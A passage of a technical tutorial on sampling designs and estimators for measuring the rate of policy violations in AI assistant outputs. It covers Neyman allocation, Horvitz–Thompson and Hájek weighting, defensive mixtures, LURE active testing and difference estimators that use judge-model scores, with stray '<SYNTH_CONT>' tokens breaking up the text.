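| Neyman | 201, 552, 1,247 | 836 | 2,700 | 6,399 | 9,935 | 0.100 points |

Proportional allocation improves on a uniform draw only by fixing how many labels each band receives. Neyman allocation increases the low band's contribution to the variance but makes the other two bands' contributions much smaller. A uniform sample would need about 5,400 labels to reach the same standard error.

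One more label in band h lowers the first sum by (NₕSₕ)²/(nₕ(nₕ+1)). Under proportional allocation, the reduction is about 500 in the high band and 2.5 in the low band, so moving a label from low to high lowers the sum substantially. Under Neyman allocation, the reduction is about 5.2 in every band. Morikawa and colleagues note that assigning labels one at a time, each to the band where it lowers the sum most, gives the best whole-number allocation. The United States uses the same procedure, with populations in place of NₕSₕ, to divide seats in the House of Representatives among the states.

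Neyman allocation and the square-root rule nearly agree when violations are rare, because √(g(1−g)) is then close to √g. They differ when g is large. Sₕ is 0.3 both in a band where 90% of outputs are violations and in one where 10% are, but the square-root rule would label the 90% band at three times the rate of the 10% band. The higher rate is needed because coin flips make the number of labels in a band random, and every violation adds to the resulting noise. Liu shows that a team can remove this noise after the draw by *post-stratification*, which means computing the violation rate in each score band from the labels that fell there and weighting the bands by their known sizes. The best rates are then proportional to √(g(1−g)), as in Neyman allocation.

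Guessed labelling rates can do nearly as well as the best ones. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) gives the factor by which the variance exceeds its minimum as Σ (best share)²/(actual share), where the shares are fractions of the label budget. For the guessed rates of 20%, 10% and 1%, the factor is 1.13 if we ignore the small correction for a finite pool, and the standard error is 0.106 points instead of 0.100. Even splitting the 2,000 labels equally among the three bands would give a standard error of 0.120 points.

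In some pools, Neyman allocation gains little over proportional allocation. *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation* (2024) estimates the accuracy of image classifiers and forms strata from the predicted chance that the classifier is right. On Dmlab Frames, these predictions hardly separated correct answers from errors, so the two allocations were similar. On Stanford Cars, Neyman allocation gave a large gain because proportional allocation used too many labels on images where the model made few errors. On Pascal VOC 2007, the standard deviations were estimated poorly, so Neyman allocation gave too few labels to a stratum that varied considerably.

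### Where the violation probabilities come from

We have assumed that the team knows the violation rate in each band, which is roughly what it is trying to find out. If the classifier's scores are calibrated probabilities, the team can use them as the violation rates. Liu warns that scores often aren't calibrated, because developers commonly train classifiers on data with extra violations added or harmless items removed. Suppose half the training data were violations, the pool's true rate is 0.57%, and nothing else distorts the scores. Correcting for the base rate turns a score of 0.9 into a probability of about 4.9%, and a score of 0.1 into about 0.06%. With these corrected probabilities, the square-root rule would label the riskier output at nearly nine times the rate of the other, compared with three times if the team used the raw scores.

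Labels from earlier samples can supply the correction. Liu describes fitting a smooth curve, such as a logistic regression, to past scores and verdicts, or sorting the scores into a few buckets and using the violation rate in each. Both methods need to weight each old label by the inverse of its chance of being sampled. If the old labels in a low-score bucket include no violations, its estimated rate is zero and the next sample would skip it. A regression avoids this by extrapolating from higher scores, though the extrapolation may be wrong. The relation between scores and violations can also change as people who upload forbidden videos learn to evade the classifier, so Liu suggests using recent data or giving old data less weight.

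A team without past labels can run a small pilot, but its estimates can be badly wrong when violations are rare. A pilot of 50 labels in our low band would find no violations 95% of the time, giving an estimated standard deviation of zero. Morikawa and colleagues tested several ways of learning the allocation in a simulated pool with five strata and error rates from 2% to 35%. Treating the pilot's standard deviations as exact gave 4 to 38 times the mean squared error of the ideal Neyman allocation, depending on the budget, while an equal split gave at most 1.5 times. Their own method draws a variance for each stratum from a distribution that reflects the remaining uncertainty, then places the next label where it would help most. Its mean squared error stayed within about 15% of the ideal. For a first sample with no reliable history, an equal split seems safer than relying on a pilot.

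Updating the allocation as labels arrive helps only because it improves these guesses. *"You" Is Not Toxic* shows that if the violation probabilities are known and the labels are independent, a design that reacts to earlier labels cannot beat one with rates fixed in advance.

The number of bands matters less. Liu cites textbook advice that going beyond about five to ten strata gains little, and adds that with broad strata, fewer videos change group when engineers retrain the classifier. Strata can also be based on context instead of a classifier. For some types of violation, Meta samples views at a higher rate in contexts where a violation is more likely, such as Groups compared with the main Feed. At YouTube, combining score-based sampling with post-stratification more than tripled the number of violations in the sample and narrowed the confidence interval by over 30%.

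### Pinterest's weights

Pinterest uses a simpler formula with adjustable exponents. Dobi and colleagues give item j the sampling weight

wⱼ = Cⱼ^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε)

where Cⱼ is the item's number of views on that day, sⱼ is its risk score, and ε is the small constant that keeps low-scoring items in the sample. With ν and γ both at 0, every item has the same weight. With ν = 1 and γ = 0, the weight is proportional to views. The production system sets both exponents to 1, so an item with twice the views or twice the score has about twice the weight.

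For a rate per view, Liu's rule would use views times the square root of the violation probability, which corresponds to ν = 1 and γ = 0.5 if the risk score is a calibrated probability. If it isn't, a different exponent can work better, and Dobi and colleagues choose it by trial. For a new policy, they run γ = 0 and γ = 1 for a few days and record the number of violations, the width of the interval and the *effective sample size*, which is the number of equally weighted labels that would give about the same precision. They then use the smallest γ that yields enough violations and keeps the effective sample size above a set minimum.

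In a year of daily production samples across three policy areas, adding the score raised the share of violations in the sample by factors of 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8, compared with sampling by views alone with the same number of labels. Pinterest keeps the absolute rates confidential and doesn't report how much narrower the production intervals became. A higher share of violations usually makes the estimate more precise, but not always, as the example pool showed.

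The evidence on precision comes from a simulation by Dobi and colleagues. They generated 300,000 items with very uneven view counts and made 0.5% of them violations. For each exponent, they drew 500 samples of 10,000 items with replacement.

| Score exponent γ | Width of 95% interval | Violations in sample | Effective sample size, as share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 0.5% | – |
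| 1 | About 46% narrower than at γ = 0 | 1.9% | 0.43 |
| 2 | A further 15% or so narrower | – | 0.08 |
| 4 | 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 | 20% | About 0.01 |

At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled outputs were violations, but the interval was wider than when sampling ignored the score. Low-scoring outputs had a very small chance of selection, so the few that were sampled had very large weights and dominated the estimate.

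The results depend on the simulated scores and on the estimator. Under the stated settings, an item with a score of 0.5 has only a 0.5% chance of being a violation, so the scores are far from calibrated. This explains why an exponent of 1 or 2 did better than 0.5. The simulation also used a ratio estimator, and a single harmless item with a very large weight can distort its estimate of total views. From the same settings, we calculate that if the total were known, the interval at γ = 4 would be less than half as wide as at γ = 1. The sweep is good evidence that strong tilts are dangerous for ratio estimates, but its best exponent may not be best for other scores or estimators.

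### Several rules, targets or segments at once

A design that suits one rule can be poor for another. Suppose the violations in the example pool are disclosures of customers' addresses, and the team also wants to know how often the assistant quotes a wrong refund amount. The risk score is unrelated to refund errors, which occur in 1% of the outputs in every band. The standard deviation is therefore the same in every band, so proportional allocation is best for the refund rule, even though labels from the high band are especially useful for the address rule.

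| Design | Labels (high, middle, low) | Standard error, addresses | Standard error, refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for addresses | 201, 552, 1,247 | 0.100 points | 0.255 points |
| Best for refunds | 20, 180, 1,800 | 0.153 points | 0.220 points |
| Compromise | 136, 391, 1,473 | 0.103 points | 0.236 points |

The compromise minimises the sum of the two variances, each divided by its lowest possible value. It raises the standard error by about 3% for addresses and 7% for refunds. Kish (1988), in *Multipurpose sample designs*, argued that such compromises are feasible because most optima are very flat, and that planners should state their several purposes instead of designing for one chosen artificially.

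Choosing a compromise means deciding how much each target matters. Willems and Münnich (2026) show in *Sensitivity Analysis for Multivariate Optimal Sample Allocation* that with several targets there are generally infinitely many *efficient* allocations, in which no estimate can become more precise without another becoming less so. One way to choose among them is to give each variance a weight and minimise the weighted total. Another is to set limits. The method in *Towards Efficient Disaster Response via Cost-effective Unbiased Class Rate Estimation* (2024) doesn't split a stratum if doing so would make the estimate for any class worse than under simple random sampling. This rule can be too strict, and in our pool it would reject even the compromise, because a uniform sample gives a lower standard error for refunds (0.220).

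The same conflict arises between estimating a rate per view and estimating a rate per output. To estimate the rate per view, an answer with 1,000 views should be labelled at 1,000 times the rate of an equally risky answer with one view, until its inclusion probability reaches 1. To estimate the rate per output, both answers should be labelled at the same rate.

Labels must also be divided among segments of traffic. If 1% of the pool's outputs are in Portuguese, spread evenly over the bands, the Neyman sample contains about 20 Portuguese outputs, with fewer than one address violation among them on average. If violation patterns are similar across ten languages, estimating each language's rate equally well takes roughly equal numbers of labels per language, whereas estimating the overall rate well takes more labels in languages with more outputs. Morikawa and colleagues recommend minimum quotas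 for each stratum and a list of subgroup measures fixed in advance, since a design that optimises only the overall average may assign too few labels to small groups that matter for safety.

At Pinterest, each policy has its own sampling settings and label budget, typically 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day. Within a policy, one daily sample serves all segments. For every sampled item, the system stores the number of views by country, part of the site and age of the content. Suppose a violating item had 900 views in the home feed and 100 in search. To estimate the violation rate in search, the system counts 100 views for this item and divides by the item's original selection probability. That probability is still correct because the item was selected in the same way whichever segment is analysed later.

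Reusing the sample saves labels, but estimates for small segments can still be imprecise. For policies that are very rarely violated, Dobi and colleagues suggest more labels, stratification or combining a week's samples. Experiments are harder still, because each one divides users into groups that see different versions of the site. Xu, Paek and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing*, consider it too slow and costly to label new samples for every group and segment, so they use an unbiased labelled sample to calibrate the risk scores, then apply the calibrated scores to each group's logs. The comparison then depends on the calibration being accurate in every group, which gives up some of the protection of a random draw.

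## Why can an unbiased estimate still be far off?

Suppose the team wants to catch as many violations as possible without skipping any band. It labels all 1,000 outputs in the high band, 900 of the 9,000 in the middle band and 100 of the 90,000 in the low band. Every output has a known, positive chance of being labelled, so the weighted estimate is unbiased. The team finds 318 violations on average, compared with 73 under Neyman allocation. But the standard error is 0.287 percentage points, compared with 0.167 for a uniform sample of 2,000 outputs. A uniform sample of about 680 would give the same standard error as this design.

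The estimates fall into clumps, depending on how many violations turn up among the 100 low-band labels:

| Low-band violations found | Share of draws | Typical estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5% | 0.48% |
| One | 9.1% | 1.38% |
| Two or more | 0.5% | 2.28% or more |

Each low-band violation the team finds counts as 900, which adds 0.9 percentage points to the estimate. The team finds an average of 0.1 of them per draw, so the mean estimate is 0.48 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.57%, which is the true rate. However, hardly any single draw gives an estimate near that mean.

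The usual estimate of 0.48% is only 0.09 points too low, which is a little closer than a uniform sample typically gets. But it contains almost no information about the low band. If that band held 900 violations instead of 90, the true rate would be 1.38%, and 37% of draws would still find none of them and give about 0.48%. The team couldn't detect the error from the labels, because a band with no observed violations contributes nothing to the estimated variance. They would report a standard error of about 0.04 points, a seventh of the real one. Liu describes the same skew in simulated data resembling YouTube's, where the estimate is more often too low than too high when low-risk groups yield no positives. Sampling those groups less makes the problem worse.

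### Where the variance comes from

With independent coin flips, output i adds yᵢ²(1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ to the variance, before division by N². At the rates above, each violation adds 0 in the high band, 9 in the middle band and 899 in the low band. The 90 low-band violations account for 98% of the variance, although they are 16% of all violations. The 89,910 harmless outputs in the same band have equally small inclusion probabilities but add nothing because their labels are 0, so a small inclusion probability increases the variance only when the output's label is nonzero.

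A single output can make an unbiased estimate far off. Suppose the team uses Neyman allocation, but a fault in the classifier gives one violation an inclusion probability of 1 in 10,000. That output adds 9,999 to the sum, about as much as the rest of the pool combined (9,935). The team would miss it in 9,999 draws out of 10,000, but in the remaining draw it would raise the estimated rate by 10 percentage points.

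The design that labels the whole high band goes wrong because its labelling rates are far too unequal. It makes an output in the high band 900 times as likely to be labelled as one in the low band, compared with about 17 times under the square-root rule.

### Basu's elephants

In 1971, the statistician Debabrata Basu used this weakness to argue against the Horvitz–Thompson estimator in general, with a story now often reprinted as *The Circus Example*. A circus owner needs the total weight of his 50 elephants but wants to weigh only one. An old record shows that one elephant, Sambo, was about average, so the owner plans to weigh Sambo and multiply by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random draw. They compromise by selecting Sambo with probability 99/100 and each of the other 49 elephants with probability 1/4,900.

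The draw selects Sambo, as expected. The owner plans to estimate the herd's total weight as 50 times Sambo's, but the Horvitz–Thompson estimate is 100/99 times Sambo's weight. If the draw had selected Jumbo, the biggest elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight.

Suppose every elephant weighs 4 tonnes, so the herd weighs 200 tonnes. The estimate is 4.04 tonnes with probability 0.99 and 19,600 tonnes with probability 0.01. The average is 4 + 196 = 200 tonnes, so the estimator is unbiased here, but its standard error is about 1,950 tonnes and neither possible estimate is close to 200.

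One reply is that the sampling plan was bad, and that the variance formula would have shown this before anyone weighed an elephant. Horvitz–Thompson works well when the inclusion probabilities are roughly proportional to the values. The elephants weigh about the same, so each should have had a 1/50 chance of selection, and the estimate would then have been 50 times the selected elephant's weight.

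Another reply is to change the estimator. The Hájek estimator divides by the sum of the inverse-probability weights. With a sample of one, the inverse-probability weight cancels, so the estimate is 50 times the selected elephant's body weight under any sampling plan. Miratrix and colleagues note that Hájek often has a smaller mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth, which counts both bias and variance) than Horvitz–Thompson. But in the story, Hájek's estimate is almost always 50 times Sambo's weight, so it is good only if Sambo is still average. The owner could also multiply the herd's old total by the ratio of the selected elephant's present weight to its old one. That would work tolerably well even if Jumbo were selected, provided the elephants had all grown by similar proportions.

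The Hájek estimator, which divides by the sum of the weights, does not reduce the standard error in the example pool. In a stratified sample the weights always add up to the pool size (here 1,000 × 1 + 900 × 10 + 100 × 900 = 100,000), so the Hájek and Horvitz–Thompson estimators are identical. If a coin flip decides whether to label each output, at the same rates, Hájek's standard error is 0.290 points and Horvitz–Thompson's is 0.287. Dividing by the sum of the weights helps when a single heavy weight makes up much of that sum. Here most of the sum is spread across about 100 low-band labels, nearly all of them for harmless outputs.

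Basu was right that unbiasedness alone is a poor reason to trust an estimate, because it describes an average over all possible samples and the team draws only one. His story is less convincing as an argument against weighting in general, because it depends on selection probabilities that nobody trying to get a good estimate would choose.

### Effective sample size and what it misses

A common check on unequal weights is Kish's *effective sample size*:

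effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw², over the labelled outputs

The formula comes from the case where the labels are uncorrelated and all have the same variance σ². Their weighted average then has variance σ² × Σw²/(Σw)², while an equally weighted average of n labels has variance σ²/n. Setting these variances equal and solving for n gives the formula. If the weights are equal, n is the actual number of labels.

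A low effective sample size can be a warning, but it doesn't reliably rank designs by precision. For the design that labels the whole high band, Σw² is 1,000 × 1² + 900 × 10² + 100 × 900² = 81,091,000, so the effective sample size is 100,000²/81,091,000, or about 123 out of 2,000. The Neyman design's effective sample size is about 1,504, lower than the uniform sample's 2,000, even though the uniform sample has a much larger standard error. Judged by actual precision, the Neyman sample is worth about 5,400 uniform labels.

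Kish's formula uses only the weights and assumes they are unrelated to the labels. A good design gives large weights to outputs whose labels hardly vary, such as those in the low band, so these weights do much less harm than the formula implies.

The formula is accurate for targets that the score doesn't predict, such as the refund errors. The Neyman sample estimates their rate with a standard error of 0.255 points, compared with 0.220 for equal weights, which gives a variance ratio of 0.74, close to 1,504/2,000. The design with an effective sample size of 123 would estimate the same 1% rate with a standard error of 0.9 points. A minimum effective sample size, such as the one Pinterest sets, is therefore a sensible protection for targets nobody planned for, but a poor way to choose the best design for one rule.

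The effective sample size can also be too optimistic. *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) gives an example with 1,000 independent items. One carries a tenth of the total weight and is wrong with probability 0.85, and the others are always right. The expected weighted error rate is 8.5% and the effective sample size is 92.5, but 15% of samples contain no errors. If 92 equally weighted labels had an error rate of 8%, the chance of seeing no errors would be less than 1 in 1,000. A test that treats the sample as 92 such labels would therefore falsely conclude 15% of the time that the error rate is below 8%.

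### Limiting the weights

Several methods can keep weights from becoming too large. The table shows four of them applied to the design that labels the whole high band.

| Change | Labels (high, middle, low) | Largest weight | Standard error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000, 900, 100 | 900 | 0.287 points | 0 |
| Floor of 1% on every rate | 579, 521, 900 | 100 | 0.109 points | 0 |
| Half-and-half mixture with uniform rates | 510, 540, 950 | 95 | 0.107 points | 0 |
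| Middle and low bands merged before the draw | 1,000, then 1,000 from the other 99,000 | 99 | 0.162 points | 0 |
| Weights capped at 100 | 1,000, 900, 100 | 100 | 0.051 points | −0.08 points |

A *floor* sets a minimum inclusion probability. A floor of 1% raises the number of labels in the low band from 100 to 900, which leaves 800 fewer for the other two bands, so the team finds fewer violations. The Neyman design never goes below 1.4%, so this floor would not change it.

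A *defensive mixture* combines the intended rates with a uniform rate. For a uniform share λ,

πᵢ = λ × (uniform rate) + (1 − λ) × (intended rate)

No weight can then exceed 1/λ times the weight in a uniform sample. Liu recommends such a mixture, with λ between 0.1 and 0.5, to protect against changes in the relation between scores and violations. In the example pool, a uniform share of 10% lowers the standard error from 0.287 points to 0.178, a share of 25% lowers it to 0.132, and a share of 50% lowers it to 0.107. Mixing loses little precision if the intended design was already good. With the same three uniform shares, the Neyman design gives standard errors of 0.100, 0.101 and 0.105 points.

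The mixture also limits the variance with coin flips to at most about 1/λ times that of a uniform sample with the same budget, however misleading the score is. For a half-and-half mixture in this pool, the standard error can't exceed about 0.24 points.

The weights must use the combined probability. Suppose the team draws 1,000 outputs uniformly and 1,000 by the intended design, computes an estimate from each batch with that batch's own weights, and averages the two. The average is unbiased, but its standard error is about 0.235 points, because a low-band violation in the second batch still has a weight of 1,800. Weighting all the labels by the combined probability reduces the standard error to about 0.107 points.

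Broad strata limit the weights by giving outputs with slightly different scores the same rate. If the team merges the middle and low bands before the draw and labels 1,000 of those 99,000 outputs at random, no weight exceeds 99. This design ignores the fact that outputs in the middle band are 20 times as likely to be violations as those in the low band. Merging after the draw is riskier. Liu points out that combining two groups in which no positives turned up raises the effective sample size. But if the team pooled the 900 middle-band labels with the 100 low-band ones and weighted them all by 99, its estimates would average about 2.1%, because most of the pooled labels come from the middle band, where violations are more common.

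*Truncation* leaves the sample unchanged and lowers any weight above a cap to that cap. With a cap of 100, a low-band violation counts as 100 instead of 900. The estimates then average 0.49% instead of 0.57%, but they vary much less. The total error (the square root of the squared bias plus the squared standard error) is 0.095 percentage points, slightly less than under Neyman allocation.

That result is partly luck, because truncation comes close to ignoring the low band, which is fairly harmless when the band holds only 90 violations. With 900, the bias would be −0.8 points and the estimates would average 0.58% when the true rate was 1.38%. The size of the bias depends on the number of violations in the low band, which the sample measures badly. If the team measured the rate every week, the random errors would tend to cancel over a year but the bias would remain. For a violation rate tracked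 over time, a floor or a mixture seems the better choice, as long as the team can still change the draw.

### Active testing and LURE

The designs so far set every inclusion probability before labelling starts. In *active testing*, the evaluator picks one item at a time and can adjust the chances after each label. *Active Testing* (Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, 2021) proposed this for evaluating machine-learning models. A second model, the *surrogate*, predicts which unlabelled items are likely to have a large loss, and those items get a higher chance of being picked next.

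The usual estimator is LURE, the "levelled unbiased risk estimator", which Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) introduced in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*. With N items in the pool and M labels in total,

estimate = (1/M) × Σ Vₘ ℓₘ

Vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1/((N − m + 1) qₘ) − 1]

Here ℓₘ is the loss of the m-th item labelled, and qₘ is the probability of picking that item at step m from the N − m + 1 items still unlabelled. If every remaining item is equally likely to be picked, qₘ is 1/(N − m + 1), every weight is 1, and the estimate is the plain average.

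LURE is unbiased because it is a weighted average of M unbiased estimates, one from each step, with slightly more weight on the later ones. The estimate at step m is the sum of the losses already known plus the new loss divided by qₘ, all divided by N. As with Horvitz–Thompson, dividing by qₘ cancels the chance of selection, so the estimate's expected value is the pool's average loss, whatever the earlier labels were and however they influenced the chances.

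The draw has to be random. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) notes that LURE loses its guarantee if the evaluator always takes the item with the highest score. The correction is also necessary. When Kossen and colleagues left it out, the estimates clearly overstated the model's error, because the method is more likely to select items with large losses.

LURE doesn't make an estimate precise by itself. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, observe that LURE and uniform sampling both give unbiased estimates, so any advantage must come from choosing the items' chances of being picked well. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) states that, for non-negative losses, it is ideal to pick each item in proportion to its true loss. One label is then enough for an exact estimate, which Kossen and colleagues confirmed by letting their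 method see the true outcomes. In practice the surrogate only predicts the losses, so an item with a large loss can get a tiny chance of being picked.

LURE then has the same weakness as Horvitz–Thompson. In the design that labels the whole high band, a low-band output is one-eighteenth as likely to be labelled as under uniform sampling. If an active tester picked such an output at the first of 2,000 steps, with the same fraction of the uniform chance, its LURE weight would be 17.7. A violation would then add 17.7/2,000, or 0.88 percentage points, to the estimate, almost the same jump as before.

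### A test on language-model benchmarks

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* that this weakness matters in practice. They estimated the accuracy of language models on four benchmarks with known answers, using a smaller or weaker model as the surrogate, and simulated 3,000 samples for each setting. With 100 labels, two versions of LURE did not beat uniform sampling on any of the benchmarks.

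One version measured the surrogate's uncertainty word by word. This signal was poor, partly because a model can phrase the same answer in many ways and language models tend to be overconfident. The other version used *semantic entropy*, which measures how much repeated answers to the same question differ in meaning. It also failed, which Liu and colleagues attributed to the weights. When the surrogate is confident about a question that is hard for the target model, the question is unlikely to be selected but gets a very large weight if it is.

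Their alternative is a stratified sample. The surrogate answers each question ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one stratum, and the rest form four strata of equal size, ordered by semantic entropy. Let pₕ be the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one in stratum h. The number of labels for the stratum is proportional to

Nₕ × (√(pₕ(1 − pₕ)) + 0.75)

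The square root replaces the unknown standard deviation in Neyman allocation. It can't exceed 0.5, so adding 0.75 keeps the highest labelling rate within about 1.7 times the lowest, apart from rounding. The allocation therefore stays close to proportional.

With 70 labels, this design had up to 28% lower mean squared error than uniform sampling, or up to 15% smaller typical error. The table shows how many labels each method needed for the same precision.

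| Benchmark | Questions in pool | Uniform sampling | Approximate Neyman | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | 3,000 | 200 labels | 144 labels | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | 12,032 | 340 labels | 266 labels | 21.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 198 | 30 labels | 22 labels | 26.7% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | 4,329 | 80 labels | 68 labels | 15.0% |

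On MMLU-Redux, Liu and colleagues separated the effect of the strata from that of the allocation. Averaged over five budgets from 50 to 800 labels, proportional allocation had 91.4% of the squared error of uniform sampling, their method had 83.7%, and true Neyman allocation, which requires knowing all the labels, had 82.8%. The strata and the unequal sampling rates each contributed about half of their method's gain. Smaller differences may be noise, since at 100 labels their method appeared to beat true Neyman allocation by 5 percentage points, even though true Neyman allocation is the theoretical optimum for those strata.

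The study is good evidence against using LURE with unrestrained weights on a mediocre surrogate, but weaker evidence against LURE itself, because the stratified design also kept its rates much closer together. A LURE design with a floor or a uniform share might close some of the gap between the two designs. The savings may differ for violation rates, since wrong answers on these benchmarks are far more common than violations usually are.

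### Mixed designs on administrative texts

Koomullil tested mixtures directly. The task was to use short descriptions on tax forms to estimate how many dollars of private grants to US universities had a stated research purpose. Language models had read all 121,070 distinct descriptions, and three people had read a sample of 651 and settled their disagreements. The replays used those 651 texts as the pool, with their labels hidden, and each sampling policy could reveal a limited number of labels.

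Every policy combined predictions for the whole pool with a weighted correction from the revealed labels, so prediction errors replaced labels in the variance formula. If text i stands for mᵢ dollars and its predicted probability of being research is fᵢ, the best inclusion probability is roughly proportional to mᵢ √(fᵢ(1 − fᵢ)). The danger of this *active* design is that a text whose prediction is close to 0 or 1 has almost no chance of selection, even though the prediction may be wrong.

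The table compares typical (root-mean-square) errors in the total estimated from 100 labels. For the first column, Koomullil calibrated the predictions on two thirds of the texts and tested the policies on the rest. The second column uses uncalibrated, overconfident predictions on all 651 texts. The pools differ in size, so the figures can be compared only within a column.

| Design | Calibrated predictions | Overconfident predictions |
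|---|---|---|
| Uniform | $0.27 billion | $1.06 billion |
| Proportional to dollars | $0.32 billion | $1.31 billion |
| Active | $0.16 billion | $2.39 billion |
| Half active, half proportional to dollars | $0.21 billion | $1.41 billion |
| Half active, half uniform | $0.20 billion | $1.16 billion |

The active design was clearly the best when the predictions were calibrated, and the mixtures lost part of its advantage. When the predictions were overconfident, the active design was the worst by a wide margin. Mixing removed most of the damage, but neither mixture beat plain uniform sampling.

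On the same 651 texts, the error with calibrated predictions was $0.80 billion for the active design and $0.87 billion when half of that design was made proportional to dollars. Mixing raised the error by about 9% when the predictions were good and reduced it by about 41% when they were bad. The calibrated predictions came from models fitted to most of the pool's labels, which a real team would not have.

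Koomullil also ran a harder test, in which a policy started without any labels and every label it used counted toward a total of 100. It drew the first 25 in proportion to dollars, fitted a prediction model to them, and chose the other 75 with the mixture of active and dollar-proportional sampling. The typical error was $1.36 billion, 42% less than the $2.35 billion from 100 labels drawn in proportion to dollars and used without a model. Much of that gain may come from the predictions, because the comparison changes both the design and the estimator. The gain also depends on how freely the model can learn from the first 25 labels, and it was only 4% under the strongest restriction Koomullil tried.

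All the mixtures in these replays used equal shares, which Koomullil chose by convention. The results support giving every text some chance of selection, but they don't show how small the uniform or dollar-proportional share could safely be.

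## How far do automatic judge scores reduce the human labels needed?

A team can use automatic scores in the estimate itself as well as in the choice of outputs to label. Suppose a judge model marks every output in the example pool as 1 (violation) or 0 (harmless). It correctly flags 456 of the 570 violations (80%), misses the other 114, and wrongly flags 199 harmless outputs (0.2%). It therefore flags 655 outputs in total, which gives a violation rate of 0.655% instead of the true 0.57%. The team can estimate this error from a random sample of human labels and subtract it.

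### The difference estimator

Let fᵢ be the judge's verdict or score for output i. The true average of the pool is the judge's average plus the average of its errors:

(1/N) × Σ yᵢ = (1/N) × Σ fᵢ + (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)

The team knows the first sum on the right, because the judge has scored every output. The second is a total over the pool like any other, so the Horvitz–Thompson estimator applies to it. The result is the *difference estimator*:

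estimate = (1/N) × [Σ fᵢ + Σ Iᵢ (yᵢ − fᵢ)/πᵢ]

If coin flips select outputs at a rate of 2%, each missed violation in the sample adds 50 to the judge's count and each false flag subtracts 50. The sample contains on average 2.28 missed violations and 3.98 false flags, so the average correction is 114 − 199 = −85, which lowers the count from 655 to 570.

The estimator is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the expected value of Iᵢ is πᵢ and so the expected correction is Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ). A judge that flagged everything would start the count at 100,000, and the correction would average −99,430. The proof requires that the judge's verdicts don't depend on which outputs the team labels. A judge tuned on the same labels will usually look more accurate on those outputs than on the rest, which makes the correction too small.

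A bad judge does make the estimate less precise. For independent coin flips, the variance is

variance = (1/N²) × Σ (yᵢ − fᵢ)² (1 − πᵢ)/πᵢ

This is the Horvitz–Thompson variance with the judge's errors in place of the labels. At a 2% labelling rate, each error adds 49 to the variance. The judge makes 313 errors, so the standard error is √(313 × 49), or about 124 violations (0.124 percentage points). Without the judge, it is 167 violations.

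If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless outputs, it would make 994 false flags and 1,108 errors in all. The standard error would rise to about 233 violations, so the team would do better to ignore the judge. Using its scores reduces the variance only if it makes fewer errors than there are violations, that is, if more than half of its flags are right. With 80% recall in this pool, the false-positive rate must stay below about 0.46%.

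### Scaling the judge's verdicts

The team can limit the damage by multiplying every score by a coefficient b:

estimate = (1/N) × [b Σ fᵢ + Σ Iᵢ (yᵢ − b fᵢ)/πᵢ]

With b = 0 this is Horvitz–Thompson, and with b = 1 it is the difference estimator. Any b chosen in advance keeps the estimate unbiased. For a judge with F false flags, the sum of squared errors is

456 × (1 − b)² + 114 + F × b²

which is smallest when b = 456/(456 + F), the share of flags that are right.

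| | 0.2% false positives | 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and false flags | 456 and 199 | 456 and 994 |
| Standard error with b = 1 | 124 violations | 233 violations |
| Best b | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Standard error with best b | 111 violations | 145 violations |
| Labels needed to match 2,000 without a judge | about 900 | about 1,500 |

The team has to estimate b. With the poorer judge, a sample of 2,000 outputs contains about 29 flagged outputs, of which about nine are violations, so the estimate of b has a standard error of about 0.09. An error of that size raises the variance by only about 2.5% above its value at the best b. Fitting b on the same labels also introduces some bias, which a team can avoid by fitting b on relevant past labels if it has them.

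### The same estimator under other names

Survey statisticians call the version with a fitted coefficient b a *regression estimator*. In a simple random sample, the best b is the slope from regressing labels on scores, which is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of the scores.

*Augmented inverse-probability weighting*, which Robins, Rotnitzky and Zhao developed in 1994 for missing data, has the same form as the difference estimator. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* explains that the augmented estimator is valid if either the predictions or the labelling probabilities are correct, which is called double robustness. When outputs are drawn at random for labelling, the probabilities are correct by design, so the estimator is valid even if the predictions are wrong.

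Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced *prediction-powered inference* in 2023. It uses this formula with every output equally likely to be labelled, as Zrnic and Candès (2024) point out in *Active Statistical Inference*. A later version, PPI++, fits the coefficient. These methods usually estimate the long-run rate instead of the pool's rate. For the better judge, this raises the standard error from 0.124 to 0.126 percentage points.

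### The limit when labels are drawn uniformly

Even the best coefficient can save only a limited number of labels. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) derives a limit for the case where labels and verdicts are both 0 or 1 and humans label a random sample of the outputs the judge scored. If ρ is the correlation between labels and verdicts, no unbiased estimator that uses the labels and verdicts, but not the content of the prompts, can make n labels worth more than n/(1 − ρ²). Our two judges have ρ² of about 0.55 and 0.25, so each human label can be worth at most about 2.2 labels with the first judge and 1.3 with the second. The savings in the table nearly reach those limits.

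Their main theorem shows that if a judge agrees with the true labels at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed. They had in mind new frontier models, which may be better than any available judge.

The condition is also easy to meet when violations are rare. The model in our example succeeds (commits no violation) on 99.43% of outputs, so a judge that approved everything would be right 99.43% of the time. The poorer judge is right less often than that, 98.9% of the time, so the limit applies to it despite its high agreement. The limit does not apply to the better judge, which is right 99.7% of the time.

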